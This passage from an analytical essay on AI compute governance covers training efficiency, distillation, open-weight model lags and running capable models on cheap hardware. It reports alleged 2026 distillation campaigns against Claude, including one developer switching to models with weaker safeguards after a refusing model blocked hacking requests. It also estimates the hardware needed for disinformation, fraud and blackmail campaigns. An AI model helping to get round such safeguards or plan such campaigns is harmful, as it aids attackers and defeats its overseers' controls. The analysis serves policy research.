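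Steven Byrnes relies heavily on these experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that the halving time of about 8 months is mostly an artefact of running the transformer at ever larger scale. He thinks that changes to the core learning method, apart from the transformer itself, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He also argues that some industry figures count the same gain twice. If a laboratory buys more chips, loses efficiency in connecting them, and then recovers it through engineering, its engineers may call that a gain in methods, but an outsider has already counted it as more compute.

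Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. The total is solid, but the breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. Without the hardware factor, the gain is a hundredfold, or 1.9 times a year, which happens to match the rate Forethought gives for a developer who stays at small scale.

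But the transformer's growing advantage can't explain the gain from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3.2. Both are transformers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used less compute, so any method that works better at scale should have helped GPT-4 more. Something else must have produced most of the gain.

### The case for better data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen mostly because training data has improved. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and questions that resemble the tasks people test models on. Millidge compares this to drilling a child for an exam from birth. He also notes that the data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI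 each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI laboratories.

Millidge suggested an experiment to settle the matter, and Patel and Han later ran a similar one for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model design and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better text had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better designs the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Changing both together was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.57 each year, or by about 15 over the six years.

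A rate of 1.57 is well below even the estimate of 3, partly because Patel and Han's runs were too small to show gains that appear only at larger scale. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and material from paid experts, the kinds of improvement that Millidge thinks matter most. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't test his claim either, because they measured how well models predict text, and one co-author has acknowledged that how this relates to useful performance isn't well understood.

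Better text may also favour small developers. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good, and would run short of text if they used only the best. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Better text would then help the smallest training runs most, unlike new architectures, which help the largest most. Anyone can also download the collections that Patel and Han used, though the data that frontier laboratories buy from experts stays private.

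*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers looked for methods suited to large runs because their employers kept increasing the scale, which may partly explain why past advances favoured large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might put more effort into small runs, as university laboratories already do.

Ho thinks both scale and data matter, but he isn't sure the figures support either explanation. He leans towards data as the explanation for the most recent progress, because models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. If he is right, the compute needed for a fixed capability probably falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year in the first few years after the capability appears, and the transformer's advantage at scale does little to slow that fall.

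That rate may not last all the way down to very small runs. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 4090 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Falling from 10^27 FLOP to that level would be a drop of about 500,000-fold, which would take 12 years if the compute needed fell 3-fold each year, just under 6 years at 10-fold, and about 3 years at 60-fold. But with the usual methods, the card has only enough memory to train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, so the capability would also have to fit into a model that small. The largest fall that Mertens and colleagues found was 8,000-fold, for a test score that models had already reached by January 2023.

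## Training on the outputs of stronger models

A developer that can't afford a frontier training run may still be able to use distillation, which means training a cheaper model (the student) on the outputs of a frontier model (the teacher). The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill with far less compute, but only after somebody has trained the teacher and let others use it.

### How distillation works

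The developer starts with a large set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or requests for code. The teacher answers each one, ideally writing out its reasoning too. The developer throws away the bad answers, for instance by checking the mathematics against known solutions, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. As in pre-training, the student learns by predicting each next token, but the text now comes from the teacher. For each token, training reduces

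$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log q(v)$$

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, q(v) is the probability the student gives that token, and p(v) is the target. In the original form of distillation, the targets are the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher puts 90% on "Canberra" and 6% on "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the student trains on both numbers. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so their p is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that training on the text alone isn't strictly distillation, but most people use the word for both.

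Distillation saves compute because the teacher has already found the solutions. If a model learning by trial and error solves a problem once in a hundred tries, it has to write a hundred solutions to get one worth learning from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train, according to Epoch AI. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

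### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, is an unusually well-documented teacher. DeepSeek used it to produce 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, and fine-tuned several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on them. For the student with 32 billion parameters, one pass over that data takes

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.7 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

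A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that R1's own training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much.

That comparison understates the computing power behind the distilled model, because the student had already been through a large training run. Alibaba reported pre-training Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32-billion-parameter version comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The 4 billion tokens taught the student to reason using knowledge from pre-training. The smaller students are a better test of whether a model trained with little computing power can acquire the skills of one trained with far more.

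| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH is a set of school competition problems, AIME is a much harder competition, and GPQA asks multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. The smallest student still does well on MATH but solves only about a third as many AIME problems as its teacher. On GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, the student scores only about 9 points above chance, compared with 46 for the teacher. Scores fall most sharply below 14 billion parameters. The two smallest students' mathematics scores are probably inflated, because DeepSeek started them from versions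 of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics.

### Copying a method without the model

A developer can also imitate a stronger laboratory by working out how it trained its model. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 may have used a tenth of o1's compute, though the o1 figure is a guess. In biology, a small academic team that knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2 came fairly close to its accuracy within seven months. Their model, RoseTTAFold, used perhaps half the compute and scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

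This kind of copying doesn't require access to the stronger model, so restricting access can't prevent it. But the imitator still has to do the experiments and then the full training run. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho notes that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy finished recipes. Large laboratories also copy from small ones, especially those that publish their models. If everyone adopts a method that halves the compute needed, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still has only a tenth as much as the leader.

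### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), of secretly collecting answers from Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. All three wanted to copy Claude's skill at multi-step reasoning, using software tools or writing code. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

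Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
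| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |

The seventh, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and the public can't inspect the account records behind its claims. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency backed the general charge on 8 September, jointly naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). None of the four companies immediately answered a request for comment. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited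 Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also called the charges groundless, but added that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to fraud and the breach of its terms. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

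Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they don't show how much the students improved. Ho assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen students. At an assumed $20 per million, those tokens would cost $2 million. But some of the exchanges in the September report had purposes other than training a student on Claude's answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and Zhipu used Claude to grade answers and clean up training data.

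### Ho's estimate of the saving

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho thinks distillation is the most promising way to make up for a tenfold disadvantage through greater efficiency, because it helps the poorer developer much more than the richer one. He tentatively guesses that the saving is several-fold, but less than tenfold.

In the DeepSeek-R1 results, the compute saved by distillation varies widely between tests. The distilled models needed several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute than ordinary ones to reach a given score on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. Ho therefore looks for cases in which a student model kept about 95% of its teacher's performance across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens.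 OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts, and savings in tokens or parameters do not translate directly into savings in compute.

A fivefold saving in compute would narrow a developer's gap with the leader from tenfold to twofold. For the firm that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days, it would narrow the gap with GPT-6 Astra from 300-fold to 60-fold. If software progress cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, a fivefold saving is equivalent to waiting about eight months.

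Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. He also argues that distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. A developer that wants a model to work well in many settings still has to build the practice environments and pay for the attempts. But a strong teacher can make that cheaper. In its two reports, Anthropic describes DeepSeek using Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning and Alibaba using it to help build practice environments. Ho's estimate mostly concerns training on a teacher's answers, so it may be somewhat low.

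### Hacking as a test case

The GLM models, made by Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai outside China), are slightly less far behind the frontier at hacking than they are overall, as we would expect if narrow skills transfer more easily than broad ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier American models. It found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The difference is small, and Zhipu could have produced it by concentrating on hacking in its own training.

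A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that distilled models may seem comparable to the originals on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested this with ten hacking scenarios based on flaws that his team had found and never published, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM 5.1, which Zhipu had allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. Since the flaws were secret, Zhipu can't have trained its model on the answers. The result counts against the memorandum's general claim, but ten scenarios in one field are weak evidence about general ability, and two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM 5.1.

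A model trained only to imitate a stronger model will probably remain weaker than it. But a developer can distil the stronger model first and then improve its own model by other means, so that the stronger model's ability no longer limits it. Distillation therefore doesn't rule out Chinese developers overtaking American ones, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that because they distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

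GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August, seems to have gained much of its ability from such further training. In its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to later training on the same base model, and reports that scores on exploit-writing tests more than doubled. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says this training was expanded reinforcement learning in synthetic environments. Zhipu calls the hacking ability "emergent", though according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities.

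Anthropic says that before the release, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles, collected solutions from another American laboratory's best model, and had Opus 4.6 grade them. Both accounts can be true, and nobody outside Zhipu can say how much each kind of training contributed.

### Withholding the strongest models

Distillation can't produce the first model with a dangerous capability unless the student goes beyond its teacher. It mostly shortens the time between the first such model and the next ones. The first developer has some control over that time because it decides who can use its model.

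Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil that model or its successor, Mythos 5. Even so, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, which appeared about four months after Mythos Preview, could also build complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview but not equal to it.

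The restriction gave defenders a head start, and Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. It is less clear how much the restriction delayed Zhipu, but the delay can't have been very long, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it came out and a Chinese model came close to it within four. Zhipu might have got there even sooner if it had been able to train on Mythos Preview's answers.

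Anthropic also tried a partial restriction by selling Fable, a model of the same class, to the public but making it refuse many hacking requests. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skill, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and the other laboratory's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. One company's restrictions therefore help only until a competitor sells a comparable model with fewer.

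Blocking dangerous topics may not be enough. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distilling general reasoning can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, a developer would also have to keep its model's reasoning from being copied. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training.

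The surest way to prevent distillation is not to release the model, but the developer then loses sales that help pay for the next one. A company that accepted the loss could still use the model for its own research, while everyone else could distill only from the models that the leaders still sold. Ho expects AI help with research to matter much more within a few years, and it could widen the leaders' advantage even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

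## Running a dangerous model on ordinary hardware

*The Closing Window* points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but the finished model can run on a cluster of just a few. Cheaper training and distillation change who can build a dangerous model. Once somebody publishes or steals a model's parameters, other people can use it without paying to build it, and they need only the hardware to run it.

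### Why running a model takes so few chips

Developers train on thousands of chips mainly to finish within months. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released for download in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need 29 years to do that training, and about 5,000 years to do the 10^27 FLOP of GPT-6 Astra's. The same sixteen chips can run Kimi K2.5 because a user wants only a few thousand tokens, whereas training processed about 30 trillion.

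Memory is the main constraint on running a single copy. According to *The Closing Window*, the parameters of the top open models take up about 1 terabyte, which is the size of a trillion parameters at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen could store the parameters, and two standard eight-chip servers would leave room for working data. At $2 per chip-hour, those sixteen chips rent for $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year.

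Users can shrink a model by quantization, which means rounding each parameter so that it takes fewer bits. A model rounded to four bits takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, including some bookkeeping data. The rounding usually reduces the model's quality slightly.

| Task | Bytes per parameter | Memory needed | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a trillion parameters | 16 | 16 terabytes | 200 H100s |
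| Running the same model | 1 | 1 terabyte | 13 H100s |
| Running it at four bits | 0.54 | 540 gigabytes | 7 H100s |
| Running 40 billion parameters at four bits | 0.54 | 22 gigabytes | One gaming card |

A patient user may not need AI chips. An ordinary server can hold a terabyte of memory, and it reads only the model's active parameters for each token. If it reads 500 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most about 15 tokens a second from Kimi K2.5 at one byte per parameter. That is faster than most people read, but slow for an agent working through a long task. Downloading the one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours.

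A gaming card needs a much smaller model. Epoch AI worked out the limit for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which sells for under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 in the binary units that computers use. The card has to hold the parameters, about 2 gigabytes of overhead, and a cache of results for the text already in view. Epoch AI assumed 6.6 gigabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens, so the largest model that fits has about

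$$\frac{(29.8 - 6.6 - 2.0) \times 1.07 \times 10^{9}}{0.54} \approx 42 \text{ billion parameters}$$

which Epoch AI rounds to 40 billion. The older RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion. These limits are generous for reasoning models, which can write 20,000 tokens per answer. The cache then grows to about 15 gigabytes, and the 5090 has room for only about 25 billion parameters.

A trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter would need about 24 times the memory of an RTX 5090. Users can keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which makes it much slower, or round the parameters more coarsely, which makes it worse.

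### How far behind downloadable models are

In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured the gap each day by taking the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and finding the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. It tested significance by resampling the benchmark results many times and refitting the index each time. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples.

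That test is lenient, and it gives a shorter lag when scores are noisier. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. It beat GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out five months before it, in November.

The true lag is probably somewhat longer than either average. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public tests. The leading companies also have not released some of their most capable models, and a model without enough public results gets no score. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so there is no sign that open models are closing the gap.

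In data through August 2025, the best open models small enough to run on one gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any size. Epoch AI estimated this lag by fitting a trend line to each group and measuring the average time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on an index of several benchmarks, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

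EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, is typical. It scored 74% on GPQA in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. By then, the best closed model, Grok 4, had scored 87%.

The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because the index includes both of the other benchmarks. Small open models are also more likely to be tuned to particular tests, and Epoch AI thinks the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. But Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, which excludes large mixture-of-experts models that a user could run slowly. On LM Arena, the small models were catching up, gaining about 125 rating points a year while the frontier gained 80.

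### Whether hacking and biology show the same lag

Hacking ability seems to spread at least as fast as general ability. The most relevant comparisons are of models from Zhipu, which has published the parameters of several models, including GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. Its GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each came close at hacking to an American model about four months older, while GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a general rate, but they give no reason to expect hacking ability to spread more slowly.

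Neither comparison covered models small enough to fit on a gaming card, which would probably be further behind in hacking skill. An agent attacking a network has to keep a long record of what it has found and tried, which leaves less memory for the model's parameters. AISLE's small open models could recognise known flaws, but that is a shorter task than carrying out a complete attack.

The lag is harder to measure in biology because it starts when closed models first gave substantial help, and that date is unclear. Hong and colleagues' trial found no clear advantage for novices using the closed models of mid-2025. Anthropic's later warning, in June 2026, concerned Mythos 5. If biological ability followed the general lag of four to six months, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos 5 would arrive between October and December 2026. General scores can't confirm this, because they don't measure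 whether a model helps anyone in a laboratory.

A downloaded model is easier to misuse than an equally capable hosted one, because no company can cut off the person running it. Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that OpenAI has found and closed accounts that were using its models for cyberattacks, which makes offline models more attractive to attackers.

### Small models and harmful campaigns

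Prateek Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, studied the progress of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He used results for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The size a model needed to average 35% across six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. For each date, Puri defined the size needed as the 25th percentile of size among models that averaged above 35%.

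Hugging Face stopped the leaderboard in February 2025, so this trend is weak evidence about models from 2026. The highest average score on it was only 52%. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, in which case the smaller models are less useful than their scores suggest.

Puri then estimated the hardware needed for four kinds of harmful campaign, using real cases to set the scale. One was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 divisive tweets around the Brexit referendum. Another was a 2015 fraud in which attackers impersonated employees of the company Ubiquiti and got it to transfer over $46 million. The other two were voice-cloning scams and fake nude images for blackmail. He ran small text, image and audio models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and measured the arithmetic and memory traffic for each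 piece of content. He multiplied these by the size of each campaign, tried a range of assumptions, and widened the results tenfold in both directions.

Most of the resulting range for each campaign was within what one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could do. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri puts their price on eBay at a few thousand dollars. The formula for inference shows why so little is enough. His largest version of the Brexit campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, written by a model with 30 billion parameters:

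$$2 \times (30 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 6 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

An H100 running at 1% of its peak speed would finish in 17 hours.

Puri also reports that five ordinary uses of AI each took more compute than any of the campaigns, but that can't be right on his own figures. He estimates that a day of transcription at a 20-person call centre takes at most 10^14 FLOP, but the same formula gives about 10^16 for even his smallest Brexit campaign. His broader point still holds, because training one advertising recommender took 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP by his estimate. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that training.

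The simulation covers only the computing and doesn't test whether models of this size can deceive people well enough for the campaigns to work, which Puri says is "not totally proven". He cites an experiment in which open models with 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. For phishing, though, his evidence comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model that some small open models have since outscored on LM Arena. The simulated fraud also assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts, and gaining that control may be the hardest part.

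The campaigns also require much weaker capabilities than those that compute thresholds are meant to catch, such as writing a new exploit, helping make a pathogen or doing AI research. They are good evidence that cheap hardware is enough for fraud and propaganda, but the case for danger at larger scale depends on the lags.

### Running a model for longer instead of training it more

A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by reasoning at greater length or producing many answers for the user to choose from. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

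$$1 - (1 - p)^{k}$$

With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance and a thousand make success almost certain.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training this can replace. Their starting point is a model that gets the most out of its training compute, which by a common rule means about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Training then takes 6N × 20N, or 120N² operations. A run of 10^24 FLOP gives a model with about 90 billion parameters, which needs roughly 10^11 operations per token. The estimates compare that baseline with heavier use:

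| Kind of task | Increase in running compute | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and programming | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

On these figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 if its user applied up to a thousand times as much computing power to each answer. For most tasks, the gains level off after that.

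Making many attempts probably helps more in mathematics and programming because a user can automatically check which answers are right. Similarly, an attacker can run each exploit against a copy of the target to see whether it works. The thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw are an example. In biology, testing a candidate often takes days in a laboratory, so generating more candidates helps much less.

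The rates are rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that were not designed to measure the exchange, and because much of the data predates reasoning models. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering already has part of the gain, so someone who downloads one shouldn't expect another hundredfold gain.

Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that developers would find the exchange worthwhile, because every answer takes more computation. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many answers they need. Training with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 saves about 10^26 operations, while running the smaller model with a thousand times its usual computation takes 10^14 operations per token of final output. The extra computation cancels the saving after a trillion tokens, which the chatbot service from earlier would produce in a day. An attacker who needs a million tokens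 would use up a millionth of the saving.

### One copy and a million copies

*The Closing Window* offers the possible reply that if a model needs a great deal of computing power to run at a dangerous level, only large clusters can supply it, and a government could already be monitoring those. This holds for some dangers but not others.

If the sixteen H100s running Kimi K2.5 average 10% of peak speed when they work on many attempts at once, they would take about 40 seconds to spend a thousand times the usual compute on a thousand-token answer. Spending a million times the usual compute, the top of the range for programming, would take 11 hours. A small group could therefore give one hard problem as much running time as is likely to help. The HAWK attack was a project of this kind, though it used a model that only Anthropic could run.

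Those chips also have enough arithmetic speed to run about 500 copies at 50 tokens a second per copy, although memory would reduce that to a few dozen if each copy had to keep a long text in its context. A million copies would need at least 32,000 H100s, which is close to the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5's training cluster. That many chips would be about as hard to hide as a frontier training run if they were all in one place, but they could be spread across many sites because copies working on separate tasks barely need to communicate. Somebody would still have to buy, rent or hijack them.

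A million copies matter most where harm grows with the amount of work, as in attacking many companies at once or automating AI research. *The Closing Window* especially highlights the risk from automated research, because a model that could do it might produce rapid progress in methods without any large training run. Large companies have a great advantage in how many copies they can run. Epoch AI estimates that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, though this is an upper bound. Most would run on large companies' chips, and those companies could use far more copies to find and fix software flaws than a group with sixteen chips could use to exploit them.

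For other dangers, one copy may be enough. Puri points out that designing a deadly pathogen might take very little compute, and that producing and distributing a vaccine could be much harder than making the weapon. Running more copies for defense doesn't remove that imbalance.

A government that wanted to stop even a single copy from running would have to track very small clusters. *The Closing Window* considers this much harder than restricting training, so it recommends preventing such models from being trained at all. Deleting a model wouldn't be enough either, because training leaves many copies on different machines and no developer can yet prove to another country that all of them are gone.

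### How fast the cost of running falls

Roodman and Bye (2026) report for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

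How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. For any given score, they fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of the computing itself falls more slowly than the price.

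Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. In another study it cites, the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2 a year on a harder one.

Falling prices also make longer running affordable. If prices fell 13-fold a year, running a model for a thousand times as long would cost in 2.7 years what a normal run costs now. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold, it would take about four and a half years. These prices cover any model that reaches the score, however, and many of the cheapest models belong to companies that can refuse a request or close an account. Someone avoiding that oversight has to wait until a comparable model can be downloaded, then pay for the hardware to run it.

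## Whether general AI could be trained with little compute

The rates given so far are for large neural networks that learn mostly by predicting text. They are weak evidence about whether some other method could produce a general system with little compute from the start. The main reason to think one could is that the human brain becomes generally intelligent within a few decades and may use less computation in that time than a frontier training run does.

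### A lifetime of brain activity in FLOP

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the answer. He gave most weight to counting signals. On the figures he used, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Reproducing the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these figures gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

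He also scaled up from parts of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second.

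That is the cost of running a brain. For the cost of training one, multiply by the length of its education. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so:

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

A human brain performing 10^15 operations a second would perform about 10^24 in 30 years. A firm with 1,000 rented H100s could match that total in a month. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations, and training GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand times as many. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain gives lifetime totals from 10^22 to 10^26, all below Astra's. But if the brain performs 10^21 operations a second, which is above that range, its lifetime total would be 10^30, a thousand times Astra's. The brain is therefore not quite proof that general intelligence can be trained with little compute.

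### What the comparison leaves out

A newborn's brain already has a design that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. The lifetime total counts the computation done by one brain with that design, but not the search that produced it. But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. An AI developer would have to find a comparable design but wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search, which was mostly blind.

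People also learn from much less text than language models do. Somebody who read 3.5 words a second for 16 hours a day over 30 years would read about 3 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 5,000 times that. People learn from sight, sound and the results of their own actions too, but nobody knows how the brain learns so much from so little language. The figure of 10^24 assumes developers have found a method that learns as well as the brain does.

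A brain also stores information in the same synapses that process it, while a chip has to fetch numbers from memory. Carlsmith's estimate covers only arithmetic and assumes that memory is adequate. If a computer needed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it would need 100 terabytes of memory, as much as 1,250 H100s have. A gaming card would not have enough memory, but a medium-sized company could still afford the hardware.

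### The biological anchors

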